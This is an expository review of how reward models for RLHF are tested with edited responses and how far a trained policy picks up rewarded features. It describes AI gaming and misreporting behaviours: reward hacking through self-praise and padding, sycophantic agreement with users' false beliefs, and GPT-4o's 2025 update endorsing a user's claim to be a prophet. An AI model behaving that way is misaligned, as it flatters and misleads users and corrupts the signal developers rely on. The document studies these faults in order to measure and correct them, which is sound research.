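# Edit-based tests of reward models and what a policy can actually exploit

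## Reward models, policies and what a score difference is meant to predict

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Chatbot developers use these scores to train language models. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. When the scores derive from human judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and much of the warmth and formatting of chatbot answers comes from it.

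Since the score stands in for what people want, it matters which properties of a response change it. In an edit-based test, a researcher changes one property of a response (makes it longer, for example, or adds a compliment to the user), scores both versions, and takes the difference. That difference describes the reward model, but the researcher usually wants to know how a language model will behave after training on that reward, which takes more information than the edited pair contains.

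### From comparisons to scores

The raw material for most reward models is a set of comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. To turn the marks into scores, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests between players. Each response y to a prompt x gets a score r(x, y), and the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ depends on the difference between their scores:

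P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of half a point gives the higher-scoring response a 62% chance, a lead of one point 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. In the usual construction, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers take an existing language model, attach a small layer that converts its last internal state into a single number, and train the whole model to minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the data. This loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score and shrinks as the chosen response's lead grows.

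The formula doesn't determine the scores themselves, because adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mathematical account of deep learning, points out that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary for each prompt separately. If a poem scores 2 and an answer about income tax scores 4, the higher score is no reason to think the tax answer is better. Scores for two responses to the same prompt can be compared, so an edit-based test scores the original and the edited version against the same prompt.

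A language model can also score responses without being trained on comparisons. The developer gives it instructions, the prompt and one or more responses, and asks for a verdict. The instructions often include a rubric, a list of criteria written for that particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator's request for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its ten criteria include naming exactly five artefacts and choosing each from a different culture and period. The judge's marks against the rubric become the reward, so in training the judge serves as a reward model that turns text into a number. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI judgements have low noise and high bias. Bias is the more serious fault in training, because noise tends to average out over many samples and a consistent preference for some irrelevant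 property does not.

### From scores to a trained policy

The language model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt x, the policy π defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible responses y. In each round of training, the policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The policy therefore learns only from text it has produced, and much of the disagreement over how to test reward models stems from this.

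If the score were the only consideration, the policy could drift into text that no one would want. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language and a surfeit of special characters. To hold it back, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from which training started, the reference policy π_ref, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. The policy then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

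The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over those same responses, the logarithm of how many times more likely each one is under the policy than under the reference policy. A response that has become a hundred times more likely contributes log 100, or about 4.6. The KL coefficient β multiplies this divergence, so a larger β weakens the optimisation and keeps the policy closer to where it began.

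According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include a penalty of this kind. But *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), which studies training on tasks with checkable answers, notes that many implementations of such training drop the penalty by setting β to zero.

The KL penalty gives the size of a score difference a meaning that the comparisons alone do not. Doubling every reward at a fixed β has the same effect as halving β, so half a point may be a strong incentive in one training run and a weak one in another. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. That is true for a procedure that picks the top-scoring response, but not for training under a KL penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that, under this penalty,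 two reward models that rank every pair the same way can still produce different policies.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of responses that scored above the mean and lowers the probability of those below it, with a limit on how far one update can go and, optionally, the KL penalty. Subtracting the mean removes anything that contributes equally to every score in the group, including the arbitrary zero of the Bradley–Terry scale. *NGRPO* (2025) explains that when all the responses in a group get the same score, all the adjusted scores are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

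Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. It leaves the policy's weights unchanged and takes less compute than training. Researchers often use it as a stand-in for training because it shows which responses the reward model favours among those the policy already writes. However, Lambert reports that reinforcement learning typically moves a policy much further from its reference, measured in KL divergence, than best-of-n does, so a fault that appears only after extended optimization may not show up in a choice among sixteen samples.

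### Reward hacking

A reward model is a proxy, so a policy can raise the score without improving its answers, which is called reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking in a way that distinguishes it from ordinary improvement. It treats a judge's score as the sum of the response's true quality, a bias term for all the irrelevant features that influence the judge, and noise. Reward hacking occurs when the average bias term rises during training while average true quality stays level or falls.

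Nobody observes true quality, so researchers need a second standard to apply the definition. Lambert describes a 2022 test in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one model, and after roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score stopped carrying over to the other's. The test is lenient, because a bias that ran through the whole dataset would have affected both models and gone undetected.

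In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it endorsed one user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Lambert attributes such behaviour to preference data, which can give too much weight to sounding supportive and too little to being accurate.

### A sentence of self-praise

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training on a particular reward will make the policy praise its own answers. The worry is reasonable, since Wang and colleagues list self-praise among the exploits that developers of rubric-based training have reported. She takes a few hundred responses to programming questions, adds the sentence "This is a thorough and carefully checked answer" to each one, and finds that the score rises by 0.5 on average. This test is a counterfactual probe. Self-praise here is a feature, meaning a property that a response can have, lack, or have to a degree. The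 0.5 is the reward's sensitivity to that feature, which is how much the score changes when only that feature changes.

The policy may well learn to praise its own responses, but the sensitivity of 0.5 is not enough to predict this. The researcher also needs to know the feature's base rate, p, which is how often the policy's responses contain self-praise before training begins. Suppose training uses GRPO with eight responses to each prompt, and the sensitivity stays at 0.5 while the base rate varies. If one response in a thousand contains self-praise, fewer than one group in a hundred will include an example, so the half-point bonus will rarely affect a comparison. If one response in five contains it, about 83% of groups will include at least one example, so the bonus will affect most groups. If every response contains it, the bonus cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. In a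 similar experiment by Wang and colleagues, with a bonus of known size, the policy took several hundred training steps to begin exploiting it.

She also needs to know how else the responses with self-praise differ from the rest. An edit only adds the sentence to a response, but a policy writes whole responses, and the ones in which it praises itself may differ from the others in many ways. Suppose four responses to one prompt score 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the last contains both self-praise and a bug in the code. Without the self-praise it would have scored 0.5, so the reward model has added the full bonus. It still has the lowest score of the four, so GRPO lowers the probability of the whole response, including the self-praise. If the policy mostly praises itself when its answer is weak, training will reduce self-praise for as long as that pattern lasts, even though the reward model is biased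 towards it.

Conversely, adding or removing the numbers in a list might leave a reward model's score unchanged. But if the policy tends to use numbered lists in its more complete answers, those answers will score higher, and training will make numbered lists more common.

The reward gap is the mean reward of the policy's own responses with the feature, minus the mean reward of its responses to the same prompt without it. In the self-praise case, the sensitivity is 0.5. If the boastful responses are on average 0.8 points worse in other respects, the reward gap is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which has the opposite sign. The two numbers differ because they measure different things. The sensitivity describes the reward model, given some set of responses to edit, while the reward gap describes the reward model together with a particular policy. The researcher wants to predict the exploitable pressure,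 which also depends on both. This is how strongly training on this reward pushes this policy towards the feature, as seen in the change in the feature's rate.

The choice of test material matters for the same reason. The prompts and responses used to test a reward model make up the audit distribution. They might come from a public benchmark, other language models or an editing script, and they need not resemble what the policy writes at the start or end of training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on the audit distribution can fail to reveal whether optimisation will improve the policy. They consider a reward model that has undergone a correction meant to remove one bias, and they construct four reference policies for it. Every possible score on the audit distribution is identical in the four cases, even for an auditor who knows the true reward. After optimisation, two of the policies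 have improved in true quality, though one of these has picked up a different bias, and the other two have failed to improve or have become worse. The construction uses a simple linear model with Gaussian features, so it shows that audits can fail in this way but not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues also cite some supporting evidence from practice, a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, produced the weakest policy.

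Researchers disagree about what to measure. Some edit responses, because they think only a controlled change can show what the score depends on. Others compare the policy's own responses that have a given feature with those that lack it. They rely on the closed-form solution of the KL-regularised objective, in which the initial change in the feature's frequency is proportional to its covariance with the reward. Still others, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, run best-of-n or train briefly against the reward, and count how often the feature appears before and after.

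## The case for controlled edits of responses

Developers may use one reward model to train several policies and to pick the best of n responses from others. Researchers who favour controlled edits therefore want to know what the reward model responds to before they ask what a particular policy will do with it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) treats a reward model's sensitivity to a feature as a causal effect, so measuring it means changing that feature while holding the rest of the response fixed. That is hard to do with text, and the methods researchers have tried differ mainly in how they attempt it.

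### Comparing responses with and without the feature

The simplest method involves no editing. A researcher takes a dataset of responses, marks each one as having the feature (W = 1) or lacking it (W = 0), scores them all and subtracts one average from the other:

naive estimate = mean reward where W = 1 − mean reward where W = 0

Reber and colleagues object that this number mixes the feature's effect with the effects of whatever accompanies it in the dataset. Suppose the negative film reviews contain more typos than the positive ones. A reward model that penalises typos and ignores sentiment will give the positive reviews a higher average score, and the researcher will conclude that it rewards positive sentiment. Collecting more reviews from the same source won't help, because the estimate will converge to the wrong value. The formula also pools responses to different prompts, whose Bradley–Terry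 scores have no common zero. A feature that is more common on high-scoring prompts will therefore appear to raise the reward even if it has no effect.

### Inserting the feature

An edit can add something to a response and leave the rest unchanged, as with the sentence of self-praise. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows several edits to the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy", a reply to a question about a model's performance after an update. One adds a sentence that restates the answer at greater length, another adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate, and the smallest only changes "can" to "should".

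The two versions share most of their words, so a researcher can see what changed. But an insertion can change more than one feature. The self-praise sentence makes a response eight words longer, and a reward model that favours length would raise the score for the added length too, so the researcher would need a neutral sentence of the same length as a control. The 80–90% figure is a factual claim that nothing in the question supports, and the reward model might respond to the claim or to its careful tone. Insertion also works only for features that fit in a phrase. Helpfulness, complexity and sentiment run through a whole response, and changing them means rewriting it.

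### Rewriting, and rewriting back

Language models can do the rewriting. Reber and colleagues gave GPT-4o a response and told it to make only one change, such as making the text longer or more positive. GPT-4o usually made the requested change, but it also corrected typos and tidied the formatting, and when the response was a question, it often answered it. Comparing each original with its rewrite therefore measures the effect of the requested change combined with the effects of the unrequested ones.

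In one example from Reber and colleagues, the feature under test is whether a film review starts with a vowel. The original begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o rewrote it to begin "Great to see some of my favorite stars", and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. That comparison suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, but the rewrite also corrected the typos. They then asked GPT-4o to restore the vowel. The new version began "It was great to see", still without typos, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is surely the right answer.

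This second rewrite is the central idea of RATE, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. Write Re(y, w) for a rewrite of response y that sets the feature to w. For a response that has the feature, the estimated effect is

δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

and for a response that lacks it,

δ = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Both formulas compare scores of text that GPT-4o has rewritten, and neither uses the score of the original. A tendency such as correcting typos therefore affects both scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

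Averaging δ over different sets of responses answers different questions. Statisticians name the answers after medical trials, with the feature in the role of the treatment:

- The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the mean of δ over responses that have the feature. It measures how much they would lose without it.
- The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) is the mean over responses that lack the feature. It measures how much they would gain from it.
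- The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean over all responses, so it equals the ATT and ATU weighted by the number of responses of each kind.

Reber and colleagues found that these averages can differ substantially for the same reward model, and they see no reason to expect them to agree. Suppose self-praise adds 0.6 points to responses that lack it but accounts for only 0.2 points in responses that already have it. If a tenth of the dataset contains self-praise, the ATE is 0.56. If nine tenths does, the ATE is 0.24, although the reward model hasn't changed. The ATU is the relevant average for a researcher worried that a policy will pick up a new habit, since that policy's responses mostly lack the feature.

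### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right answer under two assumptions. They describe a response by its target feature W, the properties Z that rewriting leaves alone (such as topic and language), and the properties ξ that rewriting may disturb (such as grammar). They assume that the rewriter draws the new ξ from the same distribution whether it is adding the feature or removing it. They also assume that the reward is a sum,

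R = R_WZ(x, W, Z) + R_ξ(x, ξ)

so that the disturbed properties contribute the same amount with or without the feature. Let ξ₁ be the outcome of the first rewrite and ξ₂ that of the second. For a response with the feature, the expected difference is

E[δ] = R_WZ(x, 1, Z) − R_WZ(x, 0, Z) + E[R_ξ(x, ξ₂)] − E[R_ξ(x, ξ₁)]

The last two terms are equal because ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, so only the effect of W remains. With bounded rewards and independent samples, the estimate is unbiased and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Reber and colleagues present the theorem only as proof that imperfect rewrites can sometimes identify a causal effect, which is not obvious.

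Additivity fails whenever the feature changes how much some disturbed property affects the reward, for instance if typos lower the reward more in a formal answer than in a casual one. The assumption that rewrite errors don't depend on direction can also fail. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the RATE procedure to build test pairs and illustrates the length feature with a sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions "muscular fortification" and cortisol, so it adds detail and technical vocabulary as well as length. If a rewriter adds jargon when it lengthens a text and drops it when it shortens one, the second rewrite cannot cancel the errors of the first, and the estimate for length will include some of the effect of jargon.

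It can also be unclear what the feature means. One answer in the RATE samples says that potatoes, tomatoes and several other vegetables "are popular choices". When asked for negative sentiment, GPT-4o wrote that they "are unpopular choices", and the score fell from 0.109 to 0.090. The rewrite reversed a factual claim, so the lower score may have little to do with tone. Reber and colleagues accept that some such ambiguity is unavoidable. They recommend reading the rewrites, adjusting the instructions and avoiding datasets in which the feature makes no sense. One example is neutral questions about folding clothes, to which GPT-4o added words like "annoyingly" and "frustratingly".

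### Testing the estimator

To check RATE against a known answer, Reber and colleagues added typos only to IMDB film reviews that start with a vowel. They scored the reviews with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an open reward model, which they expected to penalise typos and ignore the first letter. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the effect of starting with a vowel grew more negative, wrongly suggesting a penalty for opening vowels, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

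They then replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment, whose output should hardly depend on length. They assembled a series of datasets from the IMDB reviews, each with about nine thousand reviews, in which length and positive sentiment were increasingly linked. In the last dataset, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate of length's effect rose steeply across the series. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted down as the link strengthened, while RATE's did not.

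These experiments favor the method. GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it changes the first letter, and a vowel has no obvious connection to spelling, so the vowel test shows that the correction works when its assumptions roughly hold. The test is weaker evidence for features like helpfulness. To study helpfulness, Reber and colleagues varied its link with complexity in HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of both. The naive estimate of helpfulness's effect rose as the link strengthened, while the rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant. The true effect is unknown, so this result shows that the rewriting estimates are stable but not whether they are accurate.

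On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Their sample answer about solid-state drives suggests how this could happen. The original is a cramped list headed "Pros for ssd's". GPT-4o lengthened it and also fixed the heading and layout, which raised the score from 0.134 to 0.174. When GPT-4o shortened it again and kept the tidier format, the score fell only to 0.163, so about three quarters of the increase came from something other than length.

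The company NCSOFT released a reward model meant to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. Measured with RATE, the improvement on length seems smaller than it first appears, and the new model may penalise complexity. But RATE measures the effect of length itself. Long responses in these datasets still tend to score higher because of other features that accompany length, and a policy in training learns from whole responses.

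### Whether people share the preference

A large sensitivity to a feature is not necessarily a fault, since readers may like the feature too. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compared reward models with people on the same edited pairs. They made 100 pairs for each of five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) and collected three human judgements on each pair. They report skew, which is how often a model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

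Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Structured responses won 89.5% of the time, yet reward models disagreed with people least on structure, at about 15%, because people mostly preferred the lists too. For vagueness and jargon, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

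Skew counts only which version scored higher. A reward model that always gives lists a hundredth of a point more has the same skew as one that always gives them two points more, but the second creates a far stronger incentive at a given KL coefficient. The human comparison identifies preferences worth correcting, but predicting how strongly those preferences will influence a policy also requires the size of the score difference.

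### Edits that reverse a comparison

Other researchers test whether an edit changes which of two responses wins. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start with a pair of responses, one of which the reward model scores higher. They ask GPT-4o to find the words relevant to one of 15 features, such as clarity, harmlessness or verbosity, and then to make the winner worse or the loser better on that feature while changing little else. An edit is a counterfactual if it reverses the result and a semifactual if it doesn't. If making answers more harmful often turns winners into losers, the reward model evidently gives weight to harmlessness.

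On pairs about harmful requests, this method found counterfactuals for both responses in 69% of cases, compared with 26% for the better of two baselines. On HelpSteer2, where responses are much longer, the rate was only 33%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind can guarantee a counterfactual.

The results also matched how the reward models were trained. Of the three that Jiang and colleagues compared, only one had trained on harmlessness data, and on harmful requests it was most sensitive to harmlessness and to whether a response avoided answering. The edits also exposed faults in that model. In one example, a user asks about betting on dog fights and the winning response avoids the question. Rewriting that response in disrespectful language raised its score, as did adding incorrect information. Two larger reward models, with eight billion parameters each, also scored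 some disrespectful versions higher.

How often edits reverse a comparison depends on how close the original scores were. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by half a point will reverse a lead of 0.3 but not a lead of 2, so the same reward model can appear sensitive on one dataset and steady on another. Jiang and colleagues find large differences between datasets and warn readers to allow for them. *DynaCF* (2026) records the change in the lead as well as whether it reverses. It removes surface cues such as formatting or verbosity from the preferred response and leaves the rejected one unchanged, so the change in the lead equals the change in the preferred response's score.

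### Edits that ought to change nothing

A good reward model should rank responses the same way after an edit that preserves their meaning, so the test doesn't require deciding how much the edited feature should affect the score. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 such edits to RewardBench. Some follow templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise through paraphrases, typos, and translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program.

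Wu and colleagues usually transform both responses in a pair and check whether the better one still scores higher, because an edit such as adding quotation marks might justify a slightly lower score. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy. Among the seven that output a score directly, the model with the highest accuracy on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

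One transformation exposed a flaw in RewardBench's mathematics problems, where the correct solution always puts its answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so some of the original accuracy depended on the formatting.

Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward models, adding a penalty to the usual loss on the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The table shows a standard model's accuracy before and after the transformations, and the drop in accuracy with and without the penalty.

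| Part of RewardBench | Standard model, original text | Standard model, transformed text | Loss, standard model | Loss, with paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 points | 7.9 points |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 points | 8.7 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 points | 5.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 points | 15.8 points |

The penalty made the model more robust to transformations absent from its training, though it reduced accuracy somewhat on the original text (by 3.1 points on Chat). Wu and colleagues then used each model to choose the best of 64 responses. A language model judge preferred the more robust model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons. This modest advantage is evidence that a reward model that is more stable under edits also selects better among a policy's own responses.

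An editor can also change the prompt and leave the response alone. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test that changes only a demographic detail in the prompt. A recent open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave the same response a higher score under prompts that specified a white or male person. The gain was 0.331 for responses sampled under white prompts and 0.153 for responses sampled under black prompts. GRPO cancels a constant preference for one version of a prompt, but the gap between the two gains means the reward model also gives a bonus to responses tailored to the prompt at hand, and GRPO will pass that bonus on to the policy.

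### Repairing reward models with edited pairs

Edited pairs can serve as training data as well as tests. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature is labeled as worse, and average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) edit the qualities that should matter, such as factuality and relevance, so they don't need a list of the ones that shouldn't. They also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties, which trains the reward model to ignore differences irrelevant to the question. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%. Srivastava and colleagues describe their edited answers as approximations, because generating true counterfactual text is intractable.

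He and colleagues' RewardExplainer, from September 2026, drops the fixed list of features. A language model reads two scored responses and proposes reasons for the difference in plain words, such as the reward model favouring friendly, validating phrases. A second language model tests each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Requiring both gives some protection against the off-target changes that RATE corrects, since a rewriter that improves every text it touches would tend to raise the score whether it adds the behaviour or removes it. He and colleagues then train the first model to prefer proposals that pass.

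For the FsfairX reward model, 48% of the best trained explainer's proposals passed in both directions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for Jiang and colleagues' method. Although the explainer was trained on the reward model's outputs, more than half of its plausible-sounding explanations failed. He and colleagues used the explainer to find six suspicious preferences, including the padding and the spurious confidence figures described earlier, and fine-tuned reward models to counter them. On a benchmark of reward hacking, FsfairX improved from 70.2% to 77.8%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so the targeted edits account for less than half of the gain.

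*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) changes only the reward model's last layer, which multiplies the model's internal state h, a long list of numbers, by a list of weights w to produce the score. It trains an encoder to summarise internal states in a small number of active dimensions, with one dimension assigned to each named feature. The encoder learns which dimension tracks length from natural differences between responses, and learns which direction means "longer" from rewrites that lengthen or shorten a response. Without the rewrites, the accuracy of the direction fell from 99% to 75%. A further term absorbs changes common to all rewrites, so that the encoder doesn't attribute them to any feature.

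To weaken a feature's influence, Liu and colleagues calculate C, the covariance between the internal state and the feature's dimension over a set of ordinary responses. They then subtract part of the weights along that direction:

w_new = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

Setting λ to 1 removes the whole component, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero, so the score no longer varies with the feature's dimension across those responses. BiasReducer therefore uses edits to identify a feature and unedited responses to decide what to remove. Across five reward models, it raised average accuracy on three benchmarks of superficial bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Fine-tuning on edited pairs mixed with ordinary data raised it by only 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points.

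Liu and colleagues also trained policies on one of the corrected reward models, which few studies of edits have done. With the original reward, GRPO lengthened Qwen3-4B's average response from 274 words to 331, and a judge's rating of unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74. With the corrected reward, the figures were 285 words and 0.58, and judged quality was slightly higher. Llama-3.2-3B became less verbose and less sycophantic under the corrected reward than it had been before training. This evidence comes from one reward model, two small policies and one judge. It shows that a repair informed by edits can change what a policy learns, but Liu and colleagues did not use a measured sensitivity to predict the size of the change.

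### Why measure the reward model alone

The main argument for editing responses is that it can separate the effect of one attribute from the effects of others that tend to occur with it. If long answers score higher, observation alone can't show whether the reward model responds to length or to the detail and tidiness that come with it. The distinction matters in training because the policy keeps changing. Early in training, weak answers can hide a reward model's bonus for self-praise, but the bonus is still there once the answers improve. In Reber and colleagues' experiments, the naive estimate changed whenever they altered the correlations in the dataset, while the RATE estimate remained stable. A developer who wants a warning that remains valid late in training therefore has good reason to prefer an edit-based estimate like RATE.

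Controlled edits can also reveal a reward model's unwanted sensitivities cheaply, before any policy exists. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice, and the method requires only access to the reward model's scores. A developer who corrects a sensitivity at this stage fixes it for every policy later trained on that reward model, including those whose behavior nobody can predict.

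RATE makes no reference to the task the reward model will be used for, which Reber and colleagues count as both a strength and a limitation. They concede that it is "not completely clear" how a reward model's sensitivity will translate into the behaviour of a language model trained on it, and they leave that question for others to explore.

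## The case for comparing the policy's own responses

Reber and colleagues start with the reward model, while other researchers start with training and use it to decide what to measure. They ask how optimisation changes the probabilities of the responses a policy already writes, a question that has an exact answer under the KL-regularised objective. Broadly, a feature becomes more common when the policy's responses that have it score higher than its responses to the same prompt that lack it. Researchers can check this without edits, using only samples from the policy, their scores and a way to tell which samples have the feature.

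### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose that training finds the policy that maximises E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), and that a policy can give any probability to any response. For a single prompt x, let Z be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses,

Z = E_ref[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

and consider the policy

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z. With this expression in place of r, the objective for any policy π becomes

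β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the KL term depends on π. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*.

This optimum is a reweighted version of the reference policy. If one response scores one point higher than another, its odds relative to the other increase by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Responses with equal scores keep their relative odds, and a response that the reference policy can't produce remains impossible.

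### From rewards to rates

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this optimum to calculate how far any feature moves. (They use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so their formulas have β where these have 1/β.) Let g(y) be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Under π*, the feature's rate is E_ref[g · exp(r/β)] / Z. Subtracting the original rate, E_ref[g], leaves E_ref[g · exp(r/β)] − E_ref[g] · E_ref[exp(r/β)] in the numerator, which is the definition of a covariance. So

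change in rate = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The equation holds at every β, and it also covers features that come in degrees, such as length, provided they have an upper limit. For a feature that is either present or absent, with base rate p, it becomes

p* − p = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over responses with the feature and m₀ is the average over those without it. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the feature. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the responses have the feature and falls to zero when none or all of them do. Shapira and colleagues work mainly on sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. If the reference policy almost never agrees with a given false belief, optimisation at moderate strength has little to amplify.

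When β is large compared with the differences in reward, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to

change in rate ≈ Cov_ref(g, r) / β = p(1 − p) · (reward gap) / β

Researchers who hold this view therefore measure the reward gap. Together with the base rate and the KL coefficient, it gives the direction and approximate size of the change in the feature's rate under weak optimisation. Shapira and colleagues also prove that, as 1/β grows, the rate always changes at a speed equal to the covariance between the feature and the reward under the current policy. The covariance under the reference policy therefore determines only the initial speed.

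Later the direction can change too, because exponential weights favour rare, very high scores. Suppose every response agreeing with the user scores 1, and corrections score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 5. The reward gap is 0.95 in favour of agreement. If half the reference policy's responses agree, the rate of agreement rises slightly at β = 1, to 52%. At β = 0.5 it falls to 3%, because the few high-scoring corrections outweigh everything else.

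Best-of-n sampling obeys a similar rule. For each response, let U be the share of the policy's responses to that prompt that score no higher. The other n − 1 draws all score no higher with probability U^(n−1), and

change in rate = n · Cov_ref(g, U^(n−1))

With n = 16, a response at the 95th percentile becomes about 7.4 times as likely and a median response about 2,000 times less likely. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so a feature becomes more common if it is overrepresented among the top-scoring responses, even if their scores are only slightly higher than the rest.

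### A strong preference and a common habit

The base rate can matter more than the size of the reward. Take a simple case in which all responses with a feature get one score and all responses without it get another, Δ points lower. The optimum then multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(Δ/β):

p* / (1 − p*) = p / (1 − p) · exp(Δ/β)

Feature A is worth two points but appears in one response in a million, while feature B is worth 0.3 points and appears in one response in ten. The optimal rates for each feature considered separately are as follows.

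| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap Δ | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Base rate p | 0.0001% | 10% |
| Rate at β = 0.5 | 0.005% | 17% |
| Rate at β = 0.1 | 99.8% | 69% |

An edit-based test would rank A as nearly seven times as serious as B. That ranking is a poor guide at β = 0.5, where A stays very rare and B becomes noticeably more common. At β = 0.1, A is the more common feature and appears in almost every response. The two are equally common at a β of about 0.146, where each would appear in 46% of responses.

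The KL penalty explains the jump. Moving a feature from one response in a million to nearly all of them adds about log(1,000,000), or 13.8, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.5 the penalty would be 6.9 points, far more than the two points of extra reward, but at β = 0.1 it is only 1.4 points, so the move raises the total score. The small-pressure formula doesn't predict this jump. At β = 0.5 it works well for B, giving 15% against the exact 17%, but for A it gives five responses in a million when the optimum has 55. A real policy could approach the optimum for A only if it sampled the feature at some point in training, which the formula assumes.

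### Testing the direction on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory with factual questions from sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenges the model's previous answer and asks whether it is sure. They generated 128 responses to each prompt, half with a system prompt to support the user's position and half with one to put factual accuracy first. They scored the responses with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human preferences.

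On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average than the corrections. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. A single average over the whole dataset would have hidden this large minority of prompts.

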